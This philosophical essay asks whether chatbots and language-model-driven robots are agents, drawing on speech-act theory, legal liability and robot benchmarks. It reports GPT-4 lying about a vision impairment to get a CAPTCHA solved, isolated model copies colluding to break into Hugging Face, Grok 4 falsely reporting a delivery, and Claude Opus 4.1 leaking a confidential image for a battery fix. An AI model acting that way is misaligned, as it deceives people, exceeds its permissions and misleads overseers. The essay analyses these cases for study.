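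On this account a speaker needs thoughts about the hearer's thoughts. *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts* (2026) argues that language models cannot have such thoughts, and so cannot perform speech acts, which are things done by saying something, such as asserting, promising or asking. Its argument is that understanding other minds depends on understanding causes, and that language models cannot learn or understand causal relations. The second claim is hard to reconcile with the latest scores on ARC-AGI-3, the test made up of unfamiliar games.

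### Is fluent language evidence of an agent?

If Grice is right, communication presupposes agency:

1. To communicate is to mean something by what one produces.
2. To mean something by it, one must have certain intentions.
3. Only agents have intentions.
4. So only agents communicate.

We could not know that a chatbot was communicating, in Grice's sense, without already knowing that it had intentions. This undermines the argument that chatbots must be agents because they communicate with us. Williams and Bayne imagine ants that by chance spell out "N'djamena is the capital of Chad" in the sand. The sentence is grammatical and true, but the ants haven't said anything.

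One could reject the first step and count honeybees as communicating, although they probably have no intentions about one another's beliefs. But a mechanical bee that people operated also directed real bees to a place, so communication in this sense doesn't require an agent. If we instead require such intentions, communication presupposes the agency we wanted to establish. Davidson's view that only creatures with language can think also gives limited support to a chatbot's agency, because he too required more than well-formed sentences.

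Fluent text can still be evidence of intention. Although a letter presupposes a writer, finding one is excellent evidence that somebody wrote it. The strength of the evidence depends on how else the text could have come about. For the ants, the alternative is luck, which would not produce fluent text for long. For a chatbot, we already have a much better explanation, which is that it was trained on text by people who did have intentions, so its fluency is far weaker evidence than a letter.

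### The view that chatbots say nothing

Williams and Bayne cite the philosopher Reto Gubelmann, among others, for the objection that chatbots lack intentions. Gubelmann concludes that chatbots perform no speech acts at all, because speaking is a kind of acting and, he argues, acting requires intentions. His test is whether we can distinguish a system's malfunctioning from its doing wrong on purpose. A police officer might write down the wrong number because she misread the plate, or she might do it deliberately. For ChatGPT to pass this test, it would have to make sense to ask whether its useless advice about hunting deer was a failure or an attempt to protect the deer. Gubelmann thinks the question makes no sense, because ChatGPT has no goals of its own.

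Air Canada's chatbot fits his view well, since nobody suspects it of trying to trick Moffatt. A test of OpenAI's GPT-4, described in *The Start Button Problem* (Calderonio, 2025), fits less well. The Alignment Research Center gave the model a task that required solving a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep programs out of websites. GPT-4 wrote to a worker on TaskRabbit, a site where people do small jobs for pay, and the worker asked whether it was a robot. When the testers prompted it to reason, it wrote, "I should not reveal that I am a robot." It then claimed to have a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

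This answer was false, but GPT-4 does not seem to have malfunctioned, because the false answer got the puzzle solved. The testers had steered it by suggesting TaskRabbit and then prompting it to reason about the worker's question, but according to Calderonio they never directly commanded it to do any of this. The answer also seems to fit Grice's first intention, since GPT-4's written reasoning was about what the worker should not find out. Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown*, holds that AI systems cannot lie, because lying requires, among other things, knowledge of the truth and a model of the other person. Even if GPT-4 only imitated how people write when they are planning to lie, as a sceptic could say, the written plan probably influenced its answer, because the plan became part of the text from which it produced that answer.

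Gubelmann can reply that he requires the goal to be the system's own, and that the testers had set GPT-4's task. That requirement seems too strict for lying. An employee who lies to a customer for her employer's benefit is also serving someone else's goal, although she has her own reasons for keeping her job. The GPT-4 case shows that we can sensibly ask whether a false answer was a failure or served a purpose, though it doesn't prove that language models have intentions.

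Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) go further than Gubelmann. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, they argue that words have a literal meaning only if they are produced with certain intentions, so a chatbot's words have none. This view makes it hard to explain what was wrong with the advice about the 90 days. Rivers and the airline's own employee agreed that the advice was misleading, but a meaningless string of letters can't mislead anyone about refunds unless the reader supplies a meaning.

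Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, agrees that the outputs are literally meaningless, but thinks that we make believe they mean something and can learn about the world this way. On this view, Moffatt would have had to take the make-believe seriously enough to spend over $1,600 because of it. It seems simpler to say that English sentences have a meaning whoever or whatever produces them, and that the open question is whether anyone *asserted* this one.

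### Having something to lose

Williams and Bayne think there is a serious case that chatbots assert things. Developers train them to be accurate, so informing people is arguably part of their function. They also behave rather like people who make assertions, since they can give reasons for a statement, defend it, and withdraw it when somebody shows it is unsupported. We also treat a chatbot's false statement differently when it appears in a short story we asked for.

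Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, accept part of this. They set two requirements for being able to assert: producing outputs whose function is to describe, and being open to sanctions from those one interacts with. A model that has only learned to predict text fails the first. A model that developers have fine-tuned for correctness may meet it, but it fails the second. As Williams and Bayne report the argument, a system is open to sanctions only if:

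1. others keep track of its credibility;
2. it is sensitive to their doing so; and
3. losing credibility is bad for it.

We can keep track of how reliable a chatbot is, and training on human feedback may make it sensitive to our assessments. Butlin and Viebahn say the obstacle is the third condition, that losing credibility must be bad for the system. They imagine a thermometer with a button that people press when a reading is wrong. After enough presses, the thermometer cleans and recalibrates itself. It meets the first two conditions, but it doesn't assert that the temperature is 20 degrees. They suggest that a system would probably have to be conscious or care about something to meet the third, and they see little reason to think that current chatbots are conscious or care about anything.

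This matches Moffatt's case, in which Air Canada lost $812 and presumably some customers' trust, while the chatbot lost nothing. The same point counts even more strongly against chatbot apologies. Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz note in *Chatbot apologies* that apologies serve to express remorse, take responsibility and repair trust, whereas chatbots produce the words of an apology because people do. But it is less clear that assertion requires having something to lose. A dying man who tells a nurse where he hid his savings has very little to lose by being wrong, and he still asserts it. Butlin and Viebahn could reply that he is at least the kind of being that can have something to lose.

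Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, uses ethics to reach a similar conclusion, that language models cannot make assertions. He considers the argument that if an airport loudspeaker announcement is an assertion when an employee makes it, it should also be one when a computer makes it, since passengers learn the same thing from it, apparently in the same way. Almotahari answers that people normally pass on knowledge by cooperating. A cooperative speaker is disposed to take the hearer's goal into account and get things right for them, which he calls discursive respect. He argues that in a joint undertaking we owe this respect to anyone who shows it to us, since otherwise we would be mooching off them. We don't owe it to language models, he reasons, so they cannot be showing it to us, and without it they cannot make assertions.

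The weak point in Almotahari's argument is the claim that we always owe something to whatever respects us. A chatbot might be disposed to weigh a customer's goal and act accordingly without our owing it anything, because it seems impossible to wrong something that has no interests. The argument would then depend, like Butlin and Viebahn's, on whether the chatbot has interests.

Either argument could succeed even if chatbots are agents. Only agents can communicate in Grice's sense, but they can also act without communicating, as a cat does when it stalks a bird. Butlin's own account of minimal agency requires the right kind of learning but not having something to lose. Of the objections so far, only Gubelmann's, that chatbots have no intentions, would also count against their being agents.

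Williams and Bayne look for a middle position. They consider how the ability to assert develops and conclude that we need a category of "proto-assertion", in which they place some chatbots. The category is clearly useful for small children. A two-year-old who says "doggy gone" is telling her father something, but she probably doesn't intend him to recognise her intentions. The comparison helps less with chatbots, since we treat the child's words as an early form of assertion partly because we know what they will develop into.

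### Speaking for the airline

Perhaps Air Canada asserted something through the chatbot, which did not have to assert anything itself. Williams and Bayne trace this idea to Philip Nickel, who compared talking machines to an eight-year-old whose father sends her to buy flour. She says the words, but the request is her father's. Butlin and Viebahn also allow that people can use AI systems to make such proxy assertions. An advantage of this proposal is that the machine needs no beliefs, intentions or interests. Williams and Bayne object that it is usually clear whose assertion a proxy is making, as it is with the father, whereas many conversations with chatbots have no obvious candidate.

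In Moffatt's case, the obvious candidate is Air Canada. But while the father decided that he wanted flour, nobody at the airline had decided to say what the chatbot said if a language model composed the reply. Air Canada's policy was the opposite of what the reply described. If the daughter asks for sugar by mistake, her father may have to pay for it, but he hasn't asked for it. Similarly, Air Canada can be liable for a statement without having asserted it in Grice's sense. The law can treat the statement as Air Canada's because the company put the chatbot on its website and customers reasonably rely on what they read there.

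Löhr (2025), in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, argues that treating chatbots as proxies leaves a gap in responsibility. When somebody tells you something, you can hold that particular speaker to it, and he thinks we must attribute such commitments to chatbots themselves to make sense of our conversations with them. He concludes that either chatbots don't really speak or we need a broader notion of responsibility. Moffatt's behaviour is some evidence against this view, because Moffatt sent a screenshot of the conversation to the airline and asked the airline for the money. People who use a chatbot as a companion may well feel differently, since they might not want to complain to customer services about a "virtual girlfriend" breaking a promise.

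In *Asymmetric Communication*, Fenoglio (2026) stops looking for a speaker on the machine's side. He accepts that people and language models communicate, because a person can interpret a model's output and respond to it, but he thinks only the person is subject to norms. Three conditions define this arrangement: only the receiver enforces standards of correctness, only humans are accountable, and an output matters only if people take it up. Moffatt's case illustrates all three. Rivers judged the reply misleading, the airline paid, and the reply mattered because Moffatt acted on it.

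Fenoglio says that more capable models would not change this, because his criterion is about a position in a social practice, which no test of behaviour can detect. That makes his view hard to refute, but it also limits what we can learn from it about agency. He is writing about agency "in the normatively relevant sense", which is close to the moral and legal sense. A machine could lack agency in that sense and still act, as a cat does. He leaves open whether future institutions could give machines the social position he requires.

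### What "agent" means in law

When an attorney or other legal agent agrees to something within their authority, the agreement binds the principal they act for. Air Canada's argument was therefore odd even on its own terms, because if the chatbot had been the airline's agent in this sense, that would normally have been a reason to hold the airline to what the chatbot said.

American contract law also uses "agent" for machines. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which nearly every US state has adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that someone uses to initiate an action or respond to electronic records without human review. Two electronic agents can form a contract that binds the people or companies using them, even if no human knew about the deal or reviewed it. This doesn't make the programs persons. They don't need intentions or the ability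 to learn, so an online shop's ordinary ordering system can qualify.

A newer law, California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, also rules out an argument very like the one Rivers attributed to Air Canada. A defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system may not claim in its defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. It can still use other defences, such as arguing that nobody could have foreseen the harm. The law does not settle whether such a system can be autonomous.

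A Munich court has ruled that Google can be liable for false claims in its AI summaries, though the ruling is subject to appeal. According to the Live Science opinion piece *AI companies don't want to be legally responsible for their chatbots*, the court sharply distinguished ordinary search results from "machine-generated assertions". A search result points to what somebody else has written, whereas a summary makes a claim of its own. A court can hold Google liable for the false claims without settling whether a machine can make assertions, which philosophers may doubt.

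These cases are easier than many others because the company both supplied the answer and expected the public to rely on it. But often one company builds a model, another puts it into a product, and a user decides what to ask. Live Science reports that OpenAI's terms in 2023 placed responsibility solely on the user. In *Care for Chatbots*, Wills asks who makes the representation when a language model generates a statement. He suggests that courts look at who controls the system, giving more weight to who understands how it works than to whose hardware it runs on. By that standard, a developer would often be a better candidate for the speaker than a customer who typed in a question.

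### Does the word hide the people responsible?

Critics of the word "agent" fear that it will shift responsibility away from companies, as Air Canada's argument failed to do. Rehak says that calling AI systems agents diverts attention from the organisations that program, buy and use them for their own purposes. If a chatbot's statements are false, people must make their claims against its operator, which may have known the truth and has its own interests. Fenoglio regards "agentic AI" as one of the most consequential myths about the technology, because it shifts perceived responsibility from institutions to machines.

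The case for calling some systems agents is that they do things nobody chose. Calderonio imagines an automatic car factory in which a person only presses the start button. One day a part is missing, and instead of stopping, the robots alter the design and make a substitute out of other parts. The car works, but nobody designed it that way. Calderonio thinks it may be too much to hold the person who pressed the button fully responsible, since they could neither foresee nor control the change. Philosophers call it a responsibility gap when nobody has enough control over a machine to be responsible for what it does. Calderonio still denies that the robots decided anything, because their program provided for such adaptations from the beginning.

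In a similar real case in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking abilities. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated copies had joined the attack after exchanging messages on an unauthorised board. Fenoglio calls this "unsupervised execution, not autonomy". He says people had set the objective, permissions and boundaries, and the models optimised for that objective by a route nobody had specified.

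That description seems accurate, but it can be true even if the models acted. When a dog bites a visitor, the dog does the biting, but its owner may have to pay. The word "agent" hides the people responsible only if we assume that whatever acts must also take the blame, and neither employment law nor Rivers's decision depends on that assumption. People can be responsible through negligence for an outcome they didn't choose, if they should have taken more care to prevent it. Negligence would also fill much of the gap in Calderonio's factory, since somebody decided to let the robots alter designs without asking.

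A machine is not an agent just because nobody chose its output, since nobody chooses a lottery machine's numbers either. The word "agent" is more informative when a system keeps finding new ways to reach a goal, because this affects what its operators should do about it. Air Canada could apparently deal with its problem by correcting what the chatbot displayed. On Fenoglio's account, nobody had told OpenAI's models to break into Hugging Face, so OpenAI could not have prevented the attack by deleting an instruction. It had to restrict what the models could reach and watch them more closely. Companies may still use the word to excuse themselves, as Rehak fears, but rules like California's deal with that danger directly, whatever we call the machines.

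## Robots directed by language models

In 2022 researchers at Google and Everyday Robots connected a language model to a robot that could fetch a sponge for a spilled drink, whereas a chatbot alone can only explain how to clean it up. The robot had a mobile base, one arm and a two-fingered gripper, and it worked in an office kitchen. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) calls the method SayCan.

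A language model on its own takes no account of what the robot can do. If somebody asks for help with a spill, it may suggest a vacuum cleaner even if there isn't one in the room. SayCan therefore restricts the robot to a fixed list of skills, each with a short description such as "find a sponge", and chooses between them like this:

1. The language model scores how probable each description is as the next step, given the request and the steps already taken.
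2. A learned function estimates from the camera image how likely the robot is to succeed if it tries that skill now.
3. The program multiplies the two scores, and the robot performs the skill with the highest product.
4. The program adds this skill to the text that the language model reads, and starts again. It stops when "done" gets the highest score.

So at each step the robot performs the skill $k$ that maximises

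$$p(k\text{ is the next step}\mid\text{request, steps so far})\times p(k\text{ succeeds}\mid\text{current situation}).$$

Suppose somebody says "I spilled my drink, can you help?" while the sponge is out of sight. The scores in this table are invented:

| Skill | First choice (useful × feasible) | Second choice, with the sponge in view |
|---|---|---|
| Find a sponge | 0.40 × 0.90 = 0.36 | 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.045 |
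| Pick up the sponge | 0.50 × 0.10 = 0.05 | 0.70 × 0.80 = 0.56 |
| Go to the table | 0.04 × 0.95 = 0.038 | 0.10 × 0.95 = 0.095 |
| Pick up the apple | 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.001 | 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.001 |

The language model would have the robot pick up the sponge immediately. But the robot is unlikely to succeed at picking up something it can't see, so it looks for a sponge first.

Ahn and colleagues tried 101 requests and had people judge the results. In the mock kitchen where it had learned its skills, the robot chose a correct plan for 84 per cent of the requests and carried out 74 per cent. In the real kitchen, these figures fell to 81 and 60 per cent. Without the second score, only 67 per cent of the plans in the mock kitchen were correct. The language model caused about two-thirds of the errors. On long requests, for example, it sometimes ended the plan after the robot had brought only one of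 two objects.

SayCan combines explicit steps towards a goal with reinforcement learning, which earlier machines had only separately. SHRDLU also worked through explicit steps, but Winograd wrote its rules about what the arm could do. SayCan's second score is learned, with a reward of 1 for completing a skill and 0 for failing. This gives the robot's words some of the symbol grounding that a model trained only on text lacks. It also partly meets Butlin's requirement that an agent learn what its outputs lead to. It does so only partly because the learned function covers one skill at a time, and the idea that a sponge helps with a spill comes from text that people wrote.

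### From images and words to movement

In SayCan, the language model only chose which skill to use, and separately trained programs moved the arm. Many newer robots use a vision-language-action model, which takes in camera images and words and outputs movements directly, for example as joint angles and gripper positions.

One such model is π0.7, which the American start-up Physical Intelligence introduced in April 2026. According to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*, it consists of a language model with four billion parameters and a smaller network that generates the motions. Besides the instruction, it can receive a picture of what the scene should look like after the next step. Another model generates these pictures while the robot works.

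On the standard theory of action, an agent needs desires. Nothing in MENACE's boxes represented winning, but a picture of a closed drawer, when the drawer is still open, represents something the robot has yet to bring about. The picture also helps guide the arm to close the drawer, so it does at least part of what a desire does.

Physical Intelligence tried π0.7 on a pair of industrial arms that it had never used to collect data on folding clothes. The arms folded T-shirts successfully 80 per cent of the time. The company says this matches the success rate of experienced human operators steering those arms through the task for the first time.

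It is harder to say how new the model's tasks were. Exame's *Startup cria robô capaz de realizar tarefas sem programação prévia* (2026) reports that in one test, the robot put a sweet potato into an air fryer 5 per cent of the time without guidance and 95 per cent of the time when a person guided it step by step. Physical Intelligence had found only two episodes in its data in which a robot closed an air fryer, plus some from a public dataset. But The Decoder points out that the public recordings show a very similar task, in which a robot arm opens an air fryer's drawer and puts a bottle inside. The company accepts that with so much data nobody can say for certain which tasks are new, but argues that generalising consists of recombining familiar pieces.

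That description seems to fit much human cooking too. The jump from 5 to 95 per cent is a bigger problem for the claim that the robot acts by itself, because the person guiding it supplied the plan. Exame also reports that π0.7 cannot carry out a long sequence, such as making toast from start to finish, from a single command.

### Unfamiliar homes and unfamiliar chores

In September 2026 the Californian company Figure tested a humanoid robot in 30 homes that it had never entered. The robot ran a model called Helix 2.5, which Figure had first trained on a large collection of data on human behaviour and then on three chores. Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) explains what counted as success:

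- *Tidying*: the robot had to put 13 to 15 scattered toys in a basket, taking at most a minute for each.
- *Folding towels*: the four corners had to meet to within an inch, and each towel could take up to three minutes.
- *Making the bed*: the pillows and both top corners of the duvet had to reach the top third of the bed, with the fabric smooth.

The robot got no credit for finishing part of a chore, and a trial counted as a failure if a person had to step in for safety. Figure had checked that none of the toys, towels or bedding appeared in the data it used to teach the chores. The robot succeeded in 56 per cent of trials, or 237 out of 420 according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant (Леви, in *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении*). An otherwise identical model without the training on human behaviour succeeded in about 9 per cent. These are the company's own figures, and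 Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes that they have not been independently peer reviewed.

Helix 2.5 worked in new homes and with new objects, but Figure had taught it all three chores. We can't tell from the test whether it could do a fourth chore or follow an instruction worded in a new way.

Robots run by the latest general-purpose language models tend to have the opposite strengths. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test from November in which nine models wrote and ran code to control a simulated humanoid. Each model practised each of ten tasks five times and kept only its own notes and code. It then attempted each task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 61 complete successes in 100 attempts. It succeeded every time at playing a given melody on a toy piano,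 adding a number on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. But no model got any laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading the dishwasher, the models got only five dishes into the rack.

The models had the most trouble with grasping. Laurente-Ticong, in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, reports that whenever a model moved a box to a shelf, the robot had squeezed the box between its palms without closing its fingers. In an extra test, the researchers told the models that a dish was fragile, and seven of the nine still broke it at least once.

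The same split appears on RoboDojo, a set of tests for robot arms. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* looks at its 42 simulated tasks. An earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, did very well at tasks such as arranging number tiles to make the largest number, but struggled with precise ones such as putting tubes in a rack. The best specialised robot models were more precise but did worse when the meaning of the task varied. Astra briefly had the highest average score, but a few more precision tasks could have put another model ahead.

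Language models are still severely limited in directing real robots. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that the best language model completes one in ten of RoboDojo's hardest real-world tasks, and that each success takes about half an hour and costs about $115. Playground, a start-up with its own index of robot models, also finds that progress has sped up sharply since September.

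Even if the language model directing a robot has some general intelligence, the robot as a whole may not have much. For example, it might be able to find checkmate but not to put a sock in a washing machine.

### Passing the butter

When a robot handles objects poorly, it can be hard to tell how well the language model directs it. The research company Andon Labs avoided this problem in *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) by using a small wheeled robot with no arms, which carried things on a tray. The company gave six language models control of the robot and asked them to deliver butter in a home or office setting. The models could drive, turn, take photographs, look at a map, and send and read messages. Three people steered the same robot with the same tools through a web page, without knowing the tasks or the layout beforehand.

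Each model tried each task five times:

| Task | Best result by any model | People |
|---|---|---|
| Drive to the exit and find the packages | 100% | 100% |
| Work out which package contains the butter | 80% | 100% |
| Notice that the user has moved, and ask where they are | 0% | 100% |
| Wait until the user confirms taking the butter | 20% | 67% |
| Split a long journey into stages of at most four metres | 60% | 100% |
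| Make the whole delivery within 15 minutes | 40% | 100% |

People averaged 95 per cent across the tasks. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 40 per cent, and a version of Gemini that Google trained for robots scored 27 per cent. Even the 60 per cent score for planning a journey overstates the models' ability. Sharrock and colleagues attribute it to luck, because the robot kept heading straight for the target regardless of walls until it happened to drift round the corner.

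Much stronger models have come out since these 2025 ones, so the scores are little evidence of what a robot could do with a current model. The way the models failed is still informative. In one run, xAI's Grok 4 sent the message "Butter delivered at your location!" and went to dock six seconds later, before anyone could have taken the butter. If the robot had been trying to get butter to a person, it should have waited to see whether the person took any.

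### Does agency require generality?

In *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, Ward (2025) treats generality as part of agency. He proposes that an AI system must have agency, an understanding of other minds, and self-awareness to be a person. He says that a system has agency to the extent that it "adapts its behaviour robustly, in a range of general environments, to achieve coherent goals". He regards this as essentially equivalent to saying that it is useful to describe the system as having beliefs and goals.

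Robust adaptation across many environments suggests that a system has a rich model of what causes what, which makes it more plausible that the system has beliefs and goals. Ward considers two kinds of system that don't adapt this robustly. A program that has learned chess may pursue its goal well in chess but be unable to act coherently anywhere else. A language model can handle many more situations, but it may change its behaviour for arbitrary reasons, such as irrelevant details in the wording of a prompt.

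Ward's phrase "to the extent that" makes agency a matter of degree, so on his account a narrow robot has little agency rather than none. But his condition combines robustness with range, and we can separate the two in robots.

A robot might be able to make only one bed, and only with the duvet in exactly the same place each time. If someone moves the duvet a few inches, the robot grasps at the air and carries on with the remaining movements. It would be hard to say that this robot was ever trying to make the bed. Helix 2.5 does better because it gets the pillows and duvet into place on many beds it has never encountered. So a system does need some robustness to have a goal like a made bed.

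This doesn't mean that a robot needs many different goals or settings to be an agent. Teaching Figure's Helix to load a dishwasher would not make its bed-making any more purposeful. Foraging bees suggest the same, since they can keep finding a feeder that researchers gradually move, and nobody requires them to act outside a bee's normal life to count as agents.

Ward's argument about causal models supports range as evidence of agency, but not as a requirement. We can sometimes get evidence of agency in another way. SHRDLU worked only in its blocks world, but we know it represented goals because we can read its program. It was also useful to describe SHRDLU as wanting to clear a block despite its narrow range, so Ward's two statements are not equivalent.

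A robot can also fail in unfamiliar surroundings and still be an agent. ZDNet Korea's *AI에게 접시 가져다달라 했더니 냉장고부터 연 이유* describes a test in which AI models and people had to work out from photographs of real kitchens where the householders kept things such as spoons and bottle openers. Several models got between 1 and 8 per cent right, when random guessing would have got 6 per cent. The three people who took the test got only 27 to 38 per cent right. A person who looks for a spoon in the wrong drawers of a friend's kitchen is still acting with a goal, and so is still an agent.

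Incoherence in a robot's goals does count against its being an agent. In Butter-Bench, no model noticed that the user was missing and asked where they had gone. This is evidence against the claim that the models wanted the user to have the butter. They may have had a simpler goal, such as reaching the marked spot and sending a message. Ward is right that coherence matters, but a robot could have coherent goals about a single chore.

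### Two ways of drawing up a profile

If agency comes in degrees, a single scale may be the wrong way to measure it. Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, proposes five dimensions:

- *Goal-directedness*: at the minimal level, the system aims for certain states in many kinds of situation and tries to maintain them when something disturbs them. At a higher level, it works out the expected value of its possible actions from the value of their outcomes.
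- *Autonomy*: at the minimal level, it starts its own behaviour. It has more autonomy if it relies on what it has learned and can develop goals that its designer did not give it.
- *Efficacy*: it affects the world without needing somebody else to carry out, supervise or correct what it does.
- *Planning*: it can pursue a goal through steps that depend on one another, over a longer or shorter time, and it has learned that some steps are worth taking for what they make possible.
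- *Intentionality*: it acts for reasons. Having beliefs and being able to reflect on its reasons, and to endorse or revise them, would be enough for this.

"Intentionality" here means roughly intentional action, which is narrower than aboutness in general. Dung requires many kinds of situation even for minimal goal-directedness, but they can all be positions on a chessboard, since he counts chess engines as goal-directed. His requirement is therefore less like Ward's condition than it sounds. He expects general intelligence to go with higher degrees of planning, not with merely being an agent.

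*Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) lists seven capacities: representing one's surroundings and options, pursuing goals, estimating the value of possible behaviours, choosing between them, planning and monitoring oneself, learning when outcomes differ from expectations, and doing all this more or less without outside control.

They apply the list to a robot vacuum cleaner that learns a map of the room by wandering at random, sets off now and then to check for dust, and turns itself on or off depending on what it finds. They compare it with the larva of a sponge, which has no proper nervous system but swims towards light and finds a place on a reef to settle. They see little reason to deny either "some title to being an agent", as long as we keep its limits in mind. A particle of dust might follow the same path across the room, but only the vacuum cleaner's path makes sense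 as a way of getting something done.

Chai and Railton also give a reason to think that agency doesn't require generality. The earliest living agents could solve only the few problems involved in surviving and reproducing. Intelligence developed alongside agency, as creatures learned from the results of what they did. If something had to be generally intelligent before it could act, there would have been no simple agents to start this process. The argument works well for animals. The order can be different in machines, since language models acquired broad abilities from text before anyone connected them to a robot, but that is no reason to deny that simpler machines can be agents.

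### The profile of a kitchen robot

A recent robot that works rather like SayCan is a good test of these lists. Berliner Zeitung's *Dieser KI-Roboter räumt eine fremde Küche auf* describes HomeBody, a system from Stanford and Caltech in which GPT-6 Astra directs a humanoid robot about 1.3 metres tall. The researchers told the robot to explore a laboratory kitchen it had never been in. Astra decided where to look, and the system built a digital copy of the room to use as its memory.

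A person then said they had forgotten their medication, and asked the robot to fetch it and throw away a carton that had gone off. Nobody had told the robot where the tablets were, so it searched its stored images and identified a drawer. It opened the drawer, handed over the tablets, then threw away the carton. Astra decides what should happen and where, using five skills such as grasping objects and opening drawers, and a laptop calculates the movements.

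Dung's criteria suggest roughly these ratings, with Chai and Railton's vacuum cleaner for comparison:

| Dimension | Kitchen robot | Evidence | Vacuum cleaner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Clear at the minimal level | If its hand closes on nothing, it tries another grip or stands somewhere else. If that fails, Astra makes a new plan. | Minimal: it keeps the floor free of dust |
| Autonomy | Mixed | It explores and maps the kitchen itself, but it waits for instructions and depends on five skills that the researchers supplied. | Mixed: it starts itself and learns its map, but the rest is built in |
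| Efficacy | Moderate | It opens drawers and hands things over. It also pauses while Astra works out what to do, and its finger motors overheat. | High, but only for cleaning floors |
| Planning | Moderate | It opens the drawer in order to reach the tablets. The plans cover short household errands. | Low |
| Intentionality | Uncertain | Its stored copy of the kitchen is available for different requests, as a belief would be. Nothing shows that it reflects on its reasons. | None evident |

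The kitchen robot's ratings are based on two tasks in one kitchen, which is much less evidence than Figure's 420 trials. The ratings could easily change with more testing.

By Chai and Railton's list, the robot also represents its surroundings and notices when a grasp has not gone as expected. Its learning is harder to assess, since it learned where things were in the kitchen but there is no sign that it got better at grasping. The models that Artificial Analysis tested would do better on learning, because they wrote notes during practice and used them in new scenes.

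The kitchen robot plans far better than the vacuum cleaner, but the vacuum cleaner starts without anyone asking. Dung would say that one system has more agency than another overall only if it is at least equal on every dimension and higher on some. By that rule, neither machine has more agency than the other, although the kitchen robot is obviously more intelligent.

### Does a profile avoid the question?

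A sceptic might accept every rating in the table and still deny that the robot acts. We could also rate washing machines on how long they run unattended and how clean they get the clothes, but good scores would not make them agents. A profile shows how machines differ in agency, but perhaps only if we have already assumed that they are agents.

Dung says that nothing is an agent without minimal goal-directedness, whatever else it can do. A robot that moved entirely at random would not meet this criterion, even if it could start itself and push things around. Dung goes further than Symons and Abumusab, who graded agency without saying clearly what the grades measured.

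But Dung bases this criterion on Dennett's intentional stance, so it is disputed for the same reasons. Searle would reject it for the kitchen robot as he would for SHRDLU, and explaining why a thermostat has no goals is as hard as explaining why it has no beliefs.

Dung also assumes that artificial agents are conceptually possible, because an account that excluded them could not describe the differences between machines. This is a good reason to want an account that allows for artificial agents, but it doesn't show that any machine is one. Dung leaves room for this doubt by allowing two readings of his project. We can take the profile as a claim about what agency really is, or only as a useful vocabulary for comparing systems. The second reading doesn't contradict the sceptic.

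Chai and Railton have a better answer to the complaint about washing machines. They say their seven capacities belong together because each contributes to pursuing a goal over time as circumstances change. When the kitchen robot misses the handle, it has to detect the miss, still have the aim of getting the tablets, and choose another way to do so. Explaining what it does next requires several of the capacities at once. A washing machine that runs through a fixed programme needs no such explanation. The word "agent" therefore describes something about the robot that "machine" does not, though this doesn't prove that the robot has beliefs in the realist's sense.

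Efficacy, one of Dung's dimensions of agency, still seems to measure something other than agency. He accepts that a person with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only with their eyes, has less agency because they have almost no efficacy. Connecting Astra to a robot increases its efficacy without changing the language model. Efficacy is how much a system can do, which matters for safety, but we expect whether it is an agent to depend more on how it directs whatever body it has.

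### Goals that somebody else has set

The robot fetched the tablets because a person wanted them. One could conclude that the person was the agent and the robot was a complicated tool for getting them out of a drawer.

Chai and Railton accept that people mostly set the goals of today's AI systems, and that the systems' freedom is limited to forming sub-goals and carrying out plans. They still call such systems agents, which implies that an agent's goals can come from outside. In their example of a driverless taxi, the passenger names the destination, but nobody could use the taxi if they also had to specify every turn and reaction to other cars. Similarly, the person in the kitchen mentioned tablets but not a drawer.

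A sceptic can reply that the robot's sub-goals have a point only because of the original request. If the person had said "never mind", the robot would have had no reason to open the drawer. But a guide dog's handler also decides where they are going, and trainers taught the dog to help, yet it is clearly doing something when it leads its handler round a hole in the pavement. So, as with the octopus and its food, the origin of a goal can't disqualify the robot. The dog differs from the robot in that it also wants its dinner and takes an interest in other dogs when it is off duty, while the kitchen robot has no other goals once it has finished its errand.

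The robot's lack of other goals is therefore a more serious objection than the source of the one it has. On Dung's account, this lack gives the robot a low score for autonomy, because highly autonomous systems develop goals that their designers did not give them. Chai and Railton note that animals and people revise their final goals as well as their plans, which lets them adapt when circumstances change. Those who tie agency to self-maintenance would say that the robot lacks something agency requires, rather than something that would only add to it.

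Sharrock and colleagues ran a test that might have revealed a need of the robot's own. They let the battery run low, made the model believe the charger was broken, and offered to fix it in exchange for an image of a confidential document on someone's laptop. Claude Opus 4.1 sent the image. That would be striking if the model did it to keep itself running, but they say it may not have understood that the document was confidential. A robot could also protect its battery only because it needs power to finish its errand, in which case charging would be a sub-goal of the errand rather than a need of the robot's own.

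The guide dog's interest in its dinner makes us confident that it is an agent, but what makes leading someone round a hole an action is how the dog guides its movements. It responds to the hole and would take another way round if the first were blocked. The kitchen robot guides its movements in a similar way when it misses the drawer handle and tries again. It can therefore be opening the drawer to get the tablets even if it doesn't care whether anyone takes them.
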